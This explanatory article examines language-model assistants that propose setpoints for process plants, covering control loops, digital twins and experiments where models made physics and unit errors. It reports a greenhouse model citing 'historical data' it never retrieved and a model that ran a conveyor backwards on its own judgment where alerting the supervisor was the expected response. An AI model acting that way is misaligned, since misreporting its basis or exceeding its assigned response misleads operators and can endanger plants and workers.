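# Safety limits of language-model assistants that suggest settings for industrial process plants

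## How a process plant is controlled and where an assistant fits in

A process plant makes its product by moving material through vessels and pipes where it is heated, cooled, mixed, separated or made to react. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water-treatment works are all process plants. Computers handle most of the minute-by-minute running of these plants, and operators supervise the computers from a control room. A new kind of tool for these operators is an assistant built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It reads plant information and proposes changes to the process, such as a new target temperature for a reactor. Some systems first test each proposal on a simulation of the plant.

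A wrong proposal matters because changing a target moves valves and pumps that control heat, pressure and hazardous material. How much harm it can do depends on the machinery between the assistant's text and the valve, and most of that machinery is decades older than language models.

### Control loops, operators and the safety system

In an invented example with round numbers, two liquids combine in a reactor and give off heat, which makes the reaction exothermic. A cooling loop holds the reactor at 340 K (67 °C), and the temperature must not go above 350 K. At the normal production rate, the cooling has to remove 1,500 kW, as much heat as 500 three-kilowatt kettles produce.

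Ten degrees is a small margin because, by a common rule of thumb, a reaction runs about twice as fast for each 10 K of warming and so releases heat about twice as fast. Cooling increases much less, because heat flows into the coolant in proportion to the temperature difference between reactor and coolant. Above some temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the coolant can remove it, and the temperature keeps rising by itself, which engineers call thermal runaway.

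A control loop keeps the reactor at 340 K. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value of 340 K, and sends a command to an actuator, here the valve that admits coolant to the jacket around the vessel. The new coolant flow changes the temperature, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such loops; operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

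Most such controllers use a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the adjustment to the coolant valve and $e$ is the error, the measured temperature minus the setpoint. If the reactor reads 342 K, the error is 2 K and the proportional term opens the valve in proportion to it. The integral term keeps opening the valve as long as any error remains, which brings the temperature all the way back to 340 K. The derivative term responds to how fast the temperature is rising. An engineer chooses the three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, and the formula then determines the valve's response to any history of readings. With a reasonable model of the reactor, the engineer can work out in advance whether the loop will settle or oscillate.

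A PID loop can no longer increase a flow once its valve is fully open. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated reactor much like the one above, with three PID loops that hold temperature, liquid level and inlet flow. When deposits foul the reactor's cooling surface, the coolant valve opens until it reaches its limit, and cooling alone can then no longer hold the temperature. The remedy is to lower the inlet-flow setpoint, so that less material reacts and less heat is released. Raising production releases more heat and uses up the same cooling margin.

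Loops can also stack, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another. Above the PID loops many plants run a supervisory optimiser, commonly model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program holds a mathematical model of the plant. At regular intervals it predicts how temperatures and flows will develop and searches for the sequence of setpoint changes with the best predicted result. In a simple form it solves

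$$\min_{\Delta u}\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} (y_k - r)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{N} (\Delta u_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_k \le T_{\max}$$

where $y_k$ is the predicted production rate $k$ steps ahead, $r$ the desired rate, $\Delta u_k$ the change in setpoint at that step, $\lambda$ a penalty on abrupt moves, and $T_{\max}$ a ceiling on the predicted temperature $T_k$. The program carries out only the first change, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. For the reactor, engineers would put $T_{\max}$ somewhere below 350 K. An MPC program with a good model could therefore push production up against the cooling limit with no language model in the plant.

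PID loops and any optimiser run on the basic control system, which in large plants is usually a distributed control system (DCS). Operators watch it on screens, change setpoints by hand and respond to alarms, which sound when a reading leaves its normal range. When something goes wrong, they have to combine information from alarms, trends, piping diagrams and written procedures, and find a way to a safe operating state without shutting the plant down. *From Detection to Action*, a second paper by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), describes two difficulties with this work. Many alarms can go off in quick succession, known as an alarm flood, and overwhelm the people on shift, and expertise varies from one shift to the next. Much of the case for an assistant is that it could help operators in these situations.

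If the loops, the optimiser and the operator all fail, the safety instrumented system acts. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. In the example reactor, it cuts off the feed at 350 K. As NIST explains, designers often keep this system independent so that a fault in the basic control system cannot impair it, and historically they left it with no network connection to the rest of the plant. Some modern designs let the two systems communicate, though the safety system must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. With full separation, an assistant that can write to the basic control system has no route to the safety valves. In an integrated design a connection exists, and engineers have to show that nothing harmful can cross it.

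Plant networks usually follow a layering known as the Purdue model. Sensors and valves sit at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the DCS and operator screens at level 2, site-wide systems such as the historian (the database of past readings) at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from several countries, sorts uses of AI by these levels. It places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data that the plant has exported. An assistant that proposes setpoints does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it needs fresh readings from levels 2 and 3, and any proposal that takes effect acts on a valve at level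 0.

### Digital models, shadows and twins

A physics-based simulation of the reactor predicts what a change would do by solving equations for the mass and energy that enter, leave and build up in the vessel. People often call such a simulation a digital twin, but they disagree on what the term covers. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature into three categories by how data flow between the simulation and the physical system. A digital model has no automatic link to the plant, so an engineer types in the readings and reads the result. In a digital shadow, live readings update the simulation automatically, but a person must carry any result back to the plant. A digital twin in the strict sense exchanges data automatically in both directions. Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications about strict twins and more about models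 and shadows.

Under this scheme, a live-updated simulation on which the assistant tests its proposals is a digital shadow if an operator enters the accepted setpoints, and a digital twin if software sends them straight to the control system. People often ignore this distinction. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call the simulated reactor itself the digital twin, although it has no physical vessel to follow. From here on, "digital twin" has its common meaning of a simulation kept in step with a particular plant by live data, however the results get back to the plant.

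### How a language model differs from a controller

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A setting called temperature (unrelated to the reactor's temperature) controls how often the procedure picks a token other than the most likely one. Engineers usually keep some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

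At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most likely token, yet its answers to the same prompt often still vary. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one short prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the server's load varied. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can change the result slightly. That can be enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*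 (Yuan et al., 2025) traced further variation to numerical precision across a range of hardware and software.

Engineers can remove this variation. When the Thinking Machines researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with their improved version and 26 with the standard software. Removing the variation weakens a common objection, which Vyas and colleagues make in their tutorial, that language models are unsuitable as direct controllers because they are stochastic. But a model that always gave the same answer would still lack what makes a PID controller trustworthy, which is a written rule connecting its readings to its output that engineers can inspect to prove that the reactor will settle. Rewording the question may also change the model's answer even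 if the plant has not changed. Repeatable mistakes are easier to investigate, though, which helps the people who audit the system.

Researchers have nonetheless put language models directly in control of equipment. *From Detection to Action*, by Vyas and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which Song and colleagues had a model choose a building's heating and air-conditioning settings at each time step. The model performed about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Control errors are more serious in an exothermic reactor than in a building, and the reactor can also change faster than the assistant can respond. When Vyas and colleagues ran their own system on the simulated reactor with two small OpenAI models, a single model call took two to three seconds on average and a whole run took 43 to 52 seconds. They consider that fast enough for supervisory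 decisions but too slow for anything that needs a response within milliseconds.

The assistant usually sits above the PID loops, where an operator or an optimiser would otherwise choose setpoints. It helps most where the answer depends on text, such as procedures, equipment notes and descriptions of faults that nobody listed in advance. The tutorial also lists cases where a language model is the wrong tool, such as plants where existing rules already cover the problem.

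### The path of a proposal

Suppose the operator of the example reactor asks the assistant whether throughput can rise by 20%. If the same share of the feed reacts as before, 20% more feed releases 20% more heat, and the cooling has to remove 1,800 kW instead of 1,500 kW. The reactor can take the increase only if its cooling has 300 kW in reserve. On a fully equipped plant, the request would take the following path.

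1. Software around the language model gathers context: present temperatures, flows and valve positions, relevant passages from procedures, and the operating envelope, meaning the range of conditions within which the plant may run. It combines these with the operator's question in a single prompt.
2. The language model writes a proposal in a fixed format that other software can read. It might be to raise the feed setpoint by 20% in four equal steps and leave the temperature setpoint at 340 K.
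3. The digital twin starts from the reactor's present state, applies the proposal and runs forward in time. This run, called a rollout, gives a predicted course for the temperature and for the coolant valve.
4. A validator, which is software outside the language model, accepts or rejects the proposal. It might require that the predicted temperature stay below 350 K and that the coolant valve never reach its stop. After a rejection the reason goes back to the model with a request for another attempt, a practice called reprompting. When the attempts or the time run out, a pre-engineered fallback takes over. For a request as unhurried as this one, the fallback can be to leave the feed alone.
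5. Write limits in the plant's own systems restrict which setpoints the assistant can change, how far and how fast.
6. The operator approves the proposal or turns it down.
7. The new setpoint reaches the feed controller. The inlet valve opens, more heat appears in the vessel, and the temperature loop opens the coolant valve to meet it. The real reactor now responds, which may differ from the twin's forecast, and the alarms and the safety instrumented system remain in place behind it.

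In their tutorial Vyas and colleagues write the middle of this path in two expressions:

$$\hat a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t), \qquad z_t = V(x_t, \hat a_t, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{M})$$

The proposal $\hat a_t$ is a random draw (written $\sim$) from the language model $\pi_\theta$, given the prompt $p_t$. The validator $V$ takes the plant's state $x_t$, the proposal, a store of plant knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ and a simulation $\mathcal{M}$, and returns a verdict $z_t$. Only accepted proposals go further, so much depends on $V$. Even when it runs as designed, its verdict can be wrong if the prompt contains a wrong reading or the simulation is out of date.

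### Advisory and closed-loop use

In advisory use, a person decides whether to carry out each proposal. In closed-loop use, software carries out accepted proposals without a person approving each one, so the path above no longer includes the sixth step. Control engineers, however, call any feedback controller "closed loop". NIST uses the term for a system whose output affects its input so as to maintain an objective, in contrast to open-loop control, which follows established settings, and manual mode, in which people do everything. The reactor's temperature controller is always closed-loop in that sense, even when the assistant is purely advisory.

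Descriptions of these systems also need careful reading. Vyas and colleagues correctly stress that the language model in their framework never holds execution authority, but the validator does. Once the validator accepts a proposal, the framework applies it without a human decision, so this is closed-loop use.

CISA and its partner agencies draw much the same line between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for managing changes, and active systems that directly influence control. In voluntary guidance, they advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. In advisory use, the operator reads "raise feed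 by 20%" before any setting changes, and can ask a colleague when someone last cleaned the cooling jacket. The first sign of a bad proposal in closed-loop use might be a coolant valve that is already almost fully open.

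## How a language model arrives at a proposed setting, and the errors it makes

When the operator of the example reactor asks whether throughput can rise by 20%, the language model cannot observe the plant directly and works only from its prompt. Some errors come from that prompt, and others from the model's reasoning.

### From plant readings to a structured action

*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) documents this step for a small automated production line at the University of Stuttgart, which stores workpieces and moves them on conveyors. Each prompt contains the model's role, a description of the sensors and actuators, the functions the model may call, the standard operating procedures, instructions on the format of the answer, and a timestamped log of recent events.

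Software has to write that log, because sensors output numbers and the model's input is text. Xia and colleagues give the example of a single bit changing from 0 to 1, which can mean that a motor is on, that a workpiece has started to move or that a logistics task has begun, depending on who needs the information. Engineers decide in advance which changes become events and how to word them, so a change that nobody wrote a rule for never reaches the model. If the prompt for the example reactor includes the temperature but leaves out the coolant valve's position, the reactor looks normal until the valve is fully open.

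The model answers in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. On the Stuttgart line, it writes a short reason and then a command, such as one that runs conveyor 1 forward for 13 seconds, so the reason is part of the text from which it produces the command. If the example reactor takes in 10 tonnes of feed an hour, the first of four steps towards a 20% increase might be `{"reason": "coolant valve at 60%, margin available", "setpoint": "reactor feed", "value": 10.5, "unit": "t/h"}`. Software can check that every field is present and that the value is a number, but a proposal that passes these checks can still contain a bad value.

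Before answering, the model can call a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a database query. The software runs the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Software can also search the plant's documents before the model starts and add the relevant passages to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) use a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to look up the equipment, limits and possible responses connected with a suspected fault in a simulated chemical plant.

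Retrieval matters most for facts that a model could not have learned in training. For a dissertation that grew out of the Stuttgart work, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) had several models turn the documentation of industrial components into standard data records. Retrieval gave the weaker models a small benefit and the stronger ones no clear gain, presumably because the stronger models had already learned the engineering vocabulary. But no model could have learned in training when someone last cleaned a particular reactor's cooling jacket, so even a very capable model needs such facts in its prompt.

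### Prompt only, past data or forecasts

*Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared three ways of giving a language model information. The test system was a 50 by 50 by 60 cm acrylic greenhouse containing a living plant, a 100 W heater and fans. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose the heater's power in 5% steps and whether to run the fan, to make the air temperature follow a changing target.

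In the prompt-only design, the model received the target, the current temperature and the temperature outside the box, and answered immediately. In the database-assisted design, it could first query records of earlier runs, including runs under model predictive control. In the prediction-assisted design, it could compare several settings on a forecasting model before choosing one. The researchers built three forecasting models from 15 recorded runs averaging 212 minutes: a linear formula, a neural network for time series (an LSTM), and a hybrid in which a neural network corrects a physics equation.

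All the designs followed the target, and the added information mostly changed the style of control. The database and LSTM versions had the lowest average error, with a prompt-only version instructed to spare the fan close behind. The hybrid model was one of the two best forecasters, but the controller using it ranked in the middle, so a better forecast did not reliably produce better control. The experiment compared the designs only with one another, so it cannot show whether an ordinary thermostat would have done better.

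The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When it made saving the fan the first priority, the prediction-assisted versions clearly cut their fan use, but they failed to follow the target whenever it fell, because the fan is the greenhouse's main means of cooling. In an MPC program, an engineer sets such a trade-off once, as a number, and can test it, whereas an operator using an assistant could shift it with a remark about saving cooling water.

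Rasheed and colleagues also published summaries of individual decisions. In one case the target was 31.0 °C and the air in the box was at 28.4 °C. The model's first database query worked, but the second, which should have fetched the recorded temperatures, never ran. The model still proposed 75% heater power with the fan on and cited "historical data" as its basis. The fan would have brought 22.6 °C air into the box, which needed to warm up.

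In another case, the model had the LSTM as a tool and had to raise the temperature from 27 °C to 30 °C. It tried four heater settings with the fan off. The forecast was 30.08 °C at full power and 28.93 °C at 80%, and the model chose 80%. The summary wrongly described 80% as closest to the target, when full power came within 0.08 °C and 80% missed by more than a degree. The model also mentioned a risk of overshoot at full power, which would be a defensible reason for its choice. Rasheed and colleagues describe this choice as the best of the combinations. Given almost the same request and the hybrid forecaster, the model chose full power. With the heater off, one forecaster predicted that the box would warm and the other that it would cool.

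*LLM experiments with simulation* (Xia, Dittler and colleagues, 2024), another Stuttgart study, extended the prediction-assisted idea by letting the model run a whole simulation step by step. It split the work among four model roles, each with its own prompt. An observer picks out the important data, a reasoner works out what to try next, a decider writes the function call that changes the simulation's settings, and a summariser reports to the user. The user asked for an even mixture of light, normal and heavy balls, which the system added to a simulated container of 10 by 10 cells and then shook. To help the model judge evenness from a grid of numbers, ordinary code calculated a score, the summed diversity of each ball's neighbours divided by the number of balls.

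The system worked in that it tried different filling orders and one to five shakes. Xia and colleagues show four runs, report no success rate or comparison with a simple search program, and leave systematic evaluation to later work.

### The two-heater experiment

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave language models direct control of two small heaters, compared the result with PID control, and published some of the models' reasoning. The experiment used two Temperature Control Lab boards, which are microcontroller kits that universities use for teaching. The models had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one heater throughout to imitate a fault.

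Each proposal set the power of both heaters, between 0 and 0.3 W, for the next 30 seconds. Further model calls checked whether the average temperature would move closer to the target and whether the powers stayed within limits. If either check failed, this triggered a new proposal. After a fixed number of rounds, the software applied the best proposal so far.

The physical rig proved hard to test on, because starting temperatures, room conditions and response times varied from run to run. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore also built a digital twin of the heaters in Python, which paused while the model worked out its answer. They scored each controller by its time-weighted mean absolute error, which counts every error in proportion to how long it lasted:

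$$\text{TW-MAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\bar T_i - T_{\text{target}}|\,\Delta t_i}{\sum_i \Delta t_i}$$

Here $\bar T_i$ is the average of the two heater temperatures during interval $i$, and $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that interval. They also reported the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large errors.

| Controller | Tested on | TW-MAE (K) | RMSE (K) | New proposals requested |
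|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Rig | 0.76 | 1.14 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Rig | 1.03 | 1.26 | 59 |
| PID | Twin | 0.21 | 0.33 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Twin | 0.62 | 1.01 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | Twin | 0.82 | 1.27 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | Twin | 1.29 | 1.74 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 | Twin | 1.88 | 2.17 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | Twin | 2.12 | 2.45 | 8 |

On the rig, GPT-3.5's time-weighted error was 35% larger than PID's. On the twin it was almost three times as large, even though the twin was paused until the model answered. The abstract's claim of "similar performance" to PID therefore needs qualifying. PID did much worse on the rig than on the twin, so disturbances on the rig probably hid part of the difference between the controllers. The table gives only one score for each configuration and no spread across repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The more capable GPT-4o made smoother moves than GPT-3.5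 but had a larger error. The Llama models, which ran on a local graphics card, did worst.

On the rig, 53 decisions took 34 seconds on average, with a range of 11 to 73. On the twin, 148 decisions averaged 12 seconds, and the slowest took 93. The average decision on the rig therefore took longer than the 30 seconds each setting was meant to cover. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference to the rig's heaters, which kept running on the old command while the model worked, so the readings had changed by the second attempt. The conflicting readings led to more rejected proposals and longer delays.

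### The model's forecast and its three physics errors

The prompts asked the model to predict the heater temperatures as well as to choose the powers. The temperature of each heater follows an energy balance:

$$m C_p \frac{dT}{dt} = q - UA\,(T - T_a) - \varepsilon\sigma A\,(T^4 - T_a^4)$$

The left side is the rate at which the heater stores heat. On the right, $q$ is the electrical power, the second term is the heat lost to the surrounding air at temperature $T_a$, and the third is the heat lost as radiation. The prompt included every constant. With a mass of 4 g and a heat capacity of 500 J/(kg K), a heater warms by half a kelvin for each joule it stores.

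Vyas and Mercangöz compared a forecast by the model with a proper numerical solution of this equation. The forecast was 0.09 K too high after 3 seconds, 1.51 K too high after 15 seconds and 3.31 K too high after 30 seconds, when the model predicted 309.52 K and the true value was 306.21 K.

The forecast rises in a straight line at 0.14 K per second, the rate at which 0.28 W would warm a heater that lost no heat. But with the constants in the prompt, a heater at 305.6 K loses about 0.23 W, which leaves only about 0.05 W to warm it. Leaving out the losses is enough to explain nearly the whole error.

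The published working contains three errors.

1. In the first example, the model gave both heaters 0.25 W without considering that one was already hotter, and the hotter one overheated.
2. In the second, it chose 0.291 W for one heater and 0.0624 W for the other, multiplied by 30 seconds to get 8.73 J and 1.872 J, and converted all of that energy into a temperature rise. For the first heater, that means a rise of 4.4 K. If the heater was at about 305.6 K, the losses would have held the true rise to about 0.9 K.
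3. In the third, it tried to solve the energy balance in a single 30-second step.

Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the third error to the use of a single step, but for these heaters that would cause an error of less than 0.1 K. The model's calculation has more serious errors. It first calculated the heat stored in heater 1 relative to the room as 20.9 J, when the correct value was 24.9 J. It then subtracted heat losses in watts from this figure in joules, which amounts to one second of cooling instead of 30. It also left out the heater's power. Even with correct arithmetic, the method would have returned 305.5 K, which is the present temperature minus one second of cooling.

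The model answered 312.3 K, but even at full power and with no heat losses, the heater could have reached only 310.1 K in 30 seconds. Heater 2's reading was below room temperature, and the model forecast that it would cool by another 4.7 K, although an object colder than the air around it warms up.

Later proposals relied on these forecasts. When the software asked for a revised setting, one model call forecast the temperatures 30 seconds ahead, and two more calls chose the powers from that forecast. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that the model's forecasts need to be grounded in a simulation that engineers have validated.

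### Fine-tuning on control commands

Besides changing the prompt, engineers can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples of the task it will perform. To collect examples, Xia and colleagues had a person operate the Stuttgart line by hand while software recorded the events and commands. This gave 100 test cases, of which 68 were routine and followed the written procedures, and 32 involved unexpected events such as a missing part or a failed sensor. A model's command counted as correct if it matched the person's.

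Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o matched all the routine commands but only 41% of the unexpected ones, for 81% overall. The open Llama 3 70B model scored 75% overall and the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 37%. The ranking is rough because there were only 32 unexpected cases. The small Qwen2 7B model matched 69% of them, far more than GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score to 100% and the scores of three open models to between 95% and 97%, which Xia's dissertation presents as evidence that training makes models suitable for control work. But the researchers tested the models on the same 100 cases they had trained them on, so the models had already seen the events that were meant to be unexpected. The scores show that a model can learn 100 commands, which has some value on a line that repeats the same work, but not how it would respond to a new event.

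Training also made two models worse. Qwen2 72B fell from 70% to 66% after a partial form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, and a Mistral 7B model began to produce unusable text. The dissertation's results table leaves out both models, but Xia warns that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour across all inputs, and recommends it only where engineers can describe the expected inputs in advance. In a process plant, rare faults are the hardest inputs to describe in advance.

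### Kinds of error

The errors in these experiments fall into five kinds: wrong physics, wrong equipment tags or units, ignored instructions, invented facts and late answers.

**Wrong physics** is hard to see in the proposal. A power of 0.25 W for each heater is within the allowed range, and only a sound forecast shows that one heater will overheat. The direction of the error also depends on the process. A straight-line forecast was too high for the heaters, but a straight line drawn from the present rate can be too low for an exothermic reactor, where heat release grows as the temperature rises.

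A proposal with the **wrong tag or unit** can look normal. A tag is the code that identifies a piece of equipment in the control system. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), the feed pumps are P-101A and P-101B, and when A fails the remedy is to start B. A command that names A instead differs from the correct one by a single letter and has no effect. The heater and greenhouse tests were unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake because each had only two devices to control.

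In the heater experiment, the model made a unit error by subtracting watts from joules. The prompts also had faults. They listed the heater's output range as 0 to 1 W in one line and 0 to 0.3 W in another, used both °C and K for the target temperature, and set one checking model's accepted output range at 0 to 30.

The same kind of slip could matter more in the example reactor. If its feed has a density of 0.8 t/m³, 10 tonnes an hour is 12.5 m³ an hour. Suppose the prompt gives the flow in cubic metres, and the model correctly adds 20% and proposes 15. If the feed controller works in tonnes, a setting of 15 raises the feed by 50%. If the same share of the feed reacts, the heat release rises from 1,500 kW to 2,250 kW.

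Models sometimes **ignored instructions** even in the simplest of these tests. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2024) asked models to switch one heater on and off for 40 minutes. The prompt gave a rule that a household thermostat could follow: heat until the temperature passes 27 °C, then wait until it drops below 25 °C to heat again. GPT-3.5 chose correctly on its first attempt 60% of the time, GPT-4o mini 72%, GPT-4 94% and GPT-4o more than 99%. In a separate path-finding task in the 2025 paper, models often repeated a route that the prompt had ruled out.

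**Invented facts** are another kind of error. The greenhouse model, for example, cited historical data that it had never retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues suggest a simple software rule that can catch this by allowing no action unless the query returned at least one row. Other invented facts are harder to catch because they sound like good judgement. In one of Xia's test cases, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds, with the stated reason of clearing a potential jam. The reference answer mentions only that the conveyor failed to move. Human raters gave the model's reason 3 out of 5 for plausibility.

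**Late answers** can cause poor control even when they are correct. In the on-off test, GPT-4 made 128 decisions in 40 minutes, about one every 19 seconds, and the heater stayed at its last setting in between. The board has no cooling, so the temperature kept rising for a while after the heater switched off. GPT-4 made the second-most accurate decisions of the four models but spent the longest outside the permitted range, 1,337 of 2,400 seconds.

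Slow answers were only part of the problem. GPT-4o answered about four times as often, almost always correctly, yet the temperature was still outside the range for 1,174 seconds. The rule allows some overshoot because it switches the heater off only after the temperature has passed the limit. When the temperature in a reactor rises quickly, the readings behind a proposal may be out of date by the time the proposal arrives.

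### Small and old models

Most of these results come from models that were old or small by 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models date from 2024. OperAItor is more recent and tests models on a much more realistic plant, a simulated reactor and distillation column with 113 variables, eight control loops, 22 alarms and 20 fault scenarios. Its four models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, are all small. None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often such a model would go wrong.

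A stronger model would probably make some of these errors less often. On the on-off rule, first-attempt accuracy rose from 60% with GPT-3.5 to above 99% with GPT-4o, and better arithmetic would remove several of the faults in the heater calculations. A stronger model may also detect contradictions in a prompt. But it cannot account for a valve position that the prompt leaves out, and it may take longer to answer if it reasons at greater length. OperAItor does not measure how much this delay would harm the process, because its benchmark stops the plant's clock while the model decides.

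Even a small model can be better than no response. Of OperAItor's 20 scenarios, 18 ended in a plant stop when nobody intervened, and 13 did when Llama 3.2 3B's proposals were applied unchecked. Four scenarios involved a loss of cooling in the column's condenser, and Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they evaluated would have allowed a recovery in those four.

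## What a digital twin can and cannot show about a proposal

The language model's own forecasts in the two-heater experiment went wrong mainly because they left out heat losses. A physics-based digital twin avoids that mistake by solving the full equations in small time steps. Its forecast can still be wrong if the plant now differs from the engineers' latest model of it, a problem called plant-model mismatch.

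### How a twin produces a forecast

A simple twin of the example reactor needs two balances, one for the material that has yet to react and one for heat:

$$V\frac{dC}{dt} = F\,(C_{\text{in}} - C) - V\,k(T)\,C$$

$$M c_p\frac{dT}{dt} = (-\Delta H)\,V\,k(T)\,C - UA\,(T - T_j)$$

In the first equation, $C$ is the concentration of unreacted feed in the vessel and $C_{\text{in}}$ is its concentration in the incoming stream. $F$ is the volume flowing through per unit time, $V$ is the liquid volume, and $k(T)$ is the reaction rate constant, which grows with temperature. In the second equation, the contents have mass $M$ and heat capacity $c_p$. They gain the heat of reaction $-\Delta H$ and lose heat to the cooling jacket at temperature $T_j$. $UA$ is the rate at which heat crosses the vessel wall per degree of temperature difference, so it depends on the wall's area and how easily heat passes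 through it. The equation assumes that the feed arrives at the reactor's temperature.

Vessel volume comes from drawings and the heat of reaction from a laboratory. Other numbers, such as $UA$, engineers have to fit to plant records, usually by least squares:

$$\min_\theta \sum_j \frac{\big(\bar z_j - z_j(\theta)\big)^2}{w_j^2}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, $\bar z_j$ for the average reading of sensor $j$, $z_j(\theta)$ for the model's value of the same quantity, and $w_j$ for the sensor's usual scatter, so a noisy sensor counts for less.

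A rollout has to start from the plant's present state. Sensors measure temperature, level and flows, but many plants have no instrument for the concentration $C$, so software has to infer it. In OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz simulate each candidate action, and the option of doing nothing, for 30 minutes with any present fault left in place. Their twin, which they label an "oracle matched-model clone", is a copy of the simulated plant with the same equations and starting state. Their results therefore show how well a language model does with a perfect twin, which no real plant has. A proposal can also pass a 30-minute rollout and cause trouble after two hours.

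### A fouled reactor with a normal temperature

With the coolant valve fully open, the jacket of the example reactor can get no colder than 300 K. At 340 K, the most heat it can remove is

$$Q_{\max} = UA \times (340 - 300)$$

Engineers fitted the twin when the cooling surface was clean and found a $UA$ of 50 kW/K, which gives 2,000 kW of cooling. The proposal to raise the feed by 20% needs 1,800 kW, so the twin predicts a steady 340 K with 200 kW to spare. Since then, deposits have lowered the real $UA$ to 42 kW/K. The jacket can now remove only 1,680 kW, which is 120 kW less than the proposal needs.

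Before the change, the twin and the reactor both show 340 K, because the temperature loop holds that value whether or not the jacket surface is fouled. To remove the current 1,500 kW, a clean jacket has to be 30 K colder than the reactor contents and a fouled one 35.7 K colder. The controller makes the jacket colder by opening the coolant valve further, so the mismatch between the twin and the reactor appears in the valve position rather than the temperature.

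The assistant proposed the increase in four equal steps, and the table gives the jacket temperature that each step requires.

| Feed (t/h) | Heat to remove (kW) | Jacket needed, twin (K) | Jacket needed, real reactor (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 1,500 | 310.0 | 304.3 |
| 10.5 | 1,575 | 308.5 | 302.5 |
| 11.0 | 1,650 | 307.0 | 300.7 |
| 11.5 | 1,725 | 305.5 | 298.9 |
| 12.0 | 1,800 | 304.0 | 297.1 |

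After the first two steps the reactor is still at 340 K, as the twin predicted, so an operator watching only the temperature would think the twin was right. The third step needs a jacket below 300 K, which the plant cannot deliver, and the temperature starts to climb. The reactor would reach its 350 K limit in about 15 minutes if the feed went all the way to 12 t/h, the vessel held 10 tonnes of liquid with a heat capacity of 4 kJ/(kg K), and heat release doubled for every 10 K. A real reactor might take longer, since a faster reaction also uses up its unreacted feed. The twin would predict a constant 340 K over the same 15 minutes.

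The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) describes a real runaway reaction that fouling contributed to. In 2006, an explosion at the Synthron plant in North Carolina killed one worker and injured 14. A customer had ordered 12% more of a paint additive than the usual batch produced, so managers scaled up the recipe. They put almost all the extra monomer, the reactive ingredient, into the first charge and used slightly less solvent. These changes raised the monomer in the vessel by 45% and the peak heat output to at least 2.3 times normal. The condenser that cooled the reactor had been in service for 30 years, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever cleaned its water side. Deposits had probably cut its cooling capacity by at least a quarter.

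Fouling was one of several causes, and the recipe change probably contributed more. The case involved no digital twin, but engineers building one would have had no data to fit a $UA$ for the condenser, because nobody had documented the condenser's capacity and the plant's instruments could not measure the load on it.

### Starting state, missing physics and unknown faults

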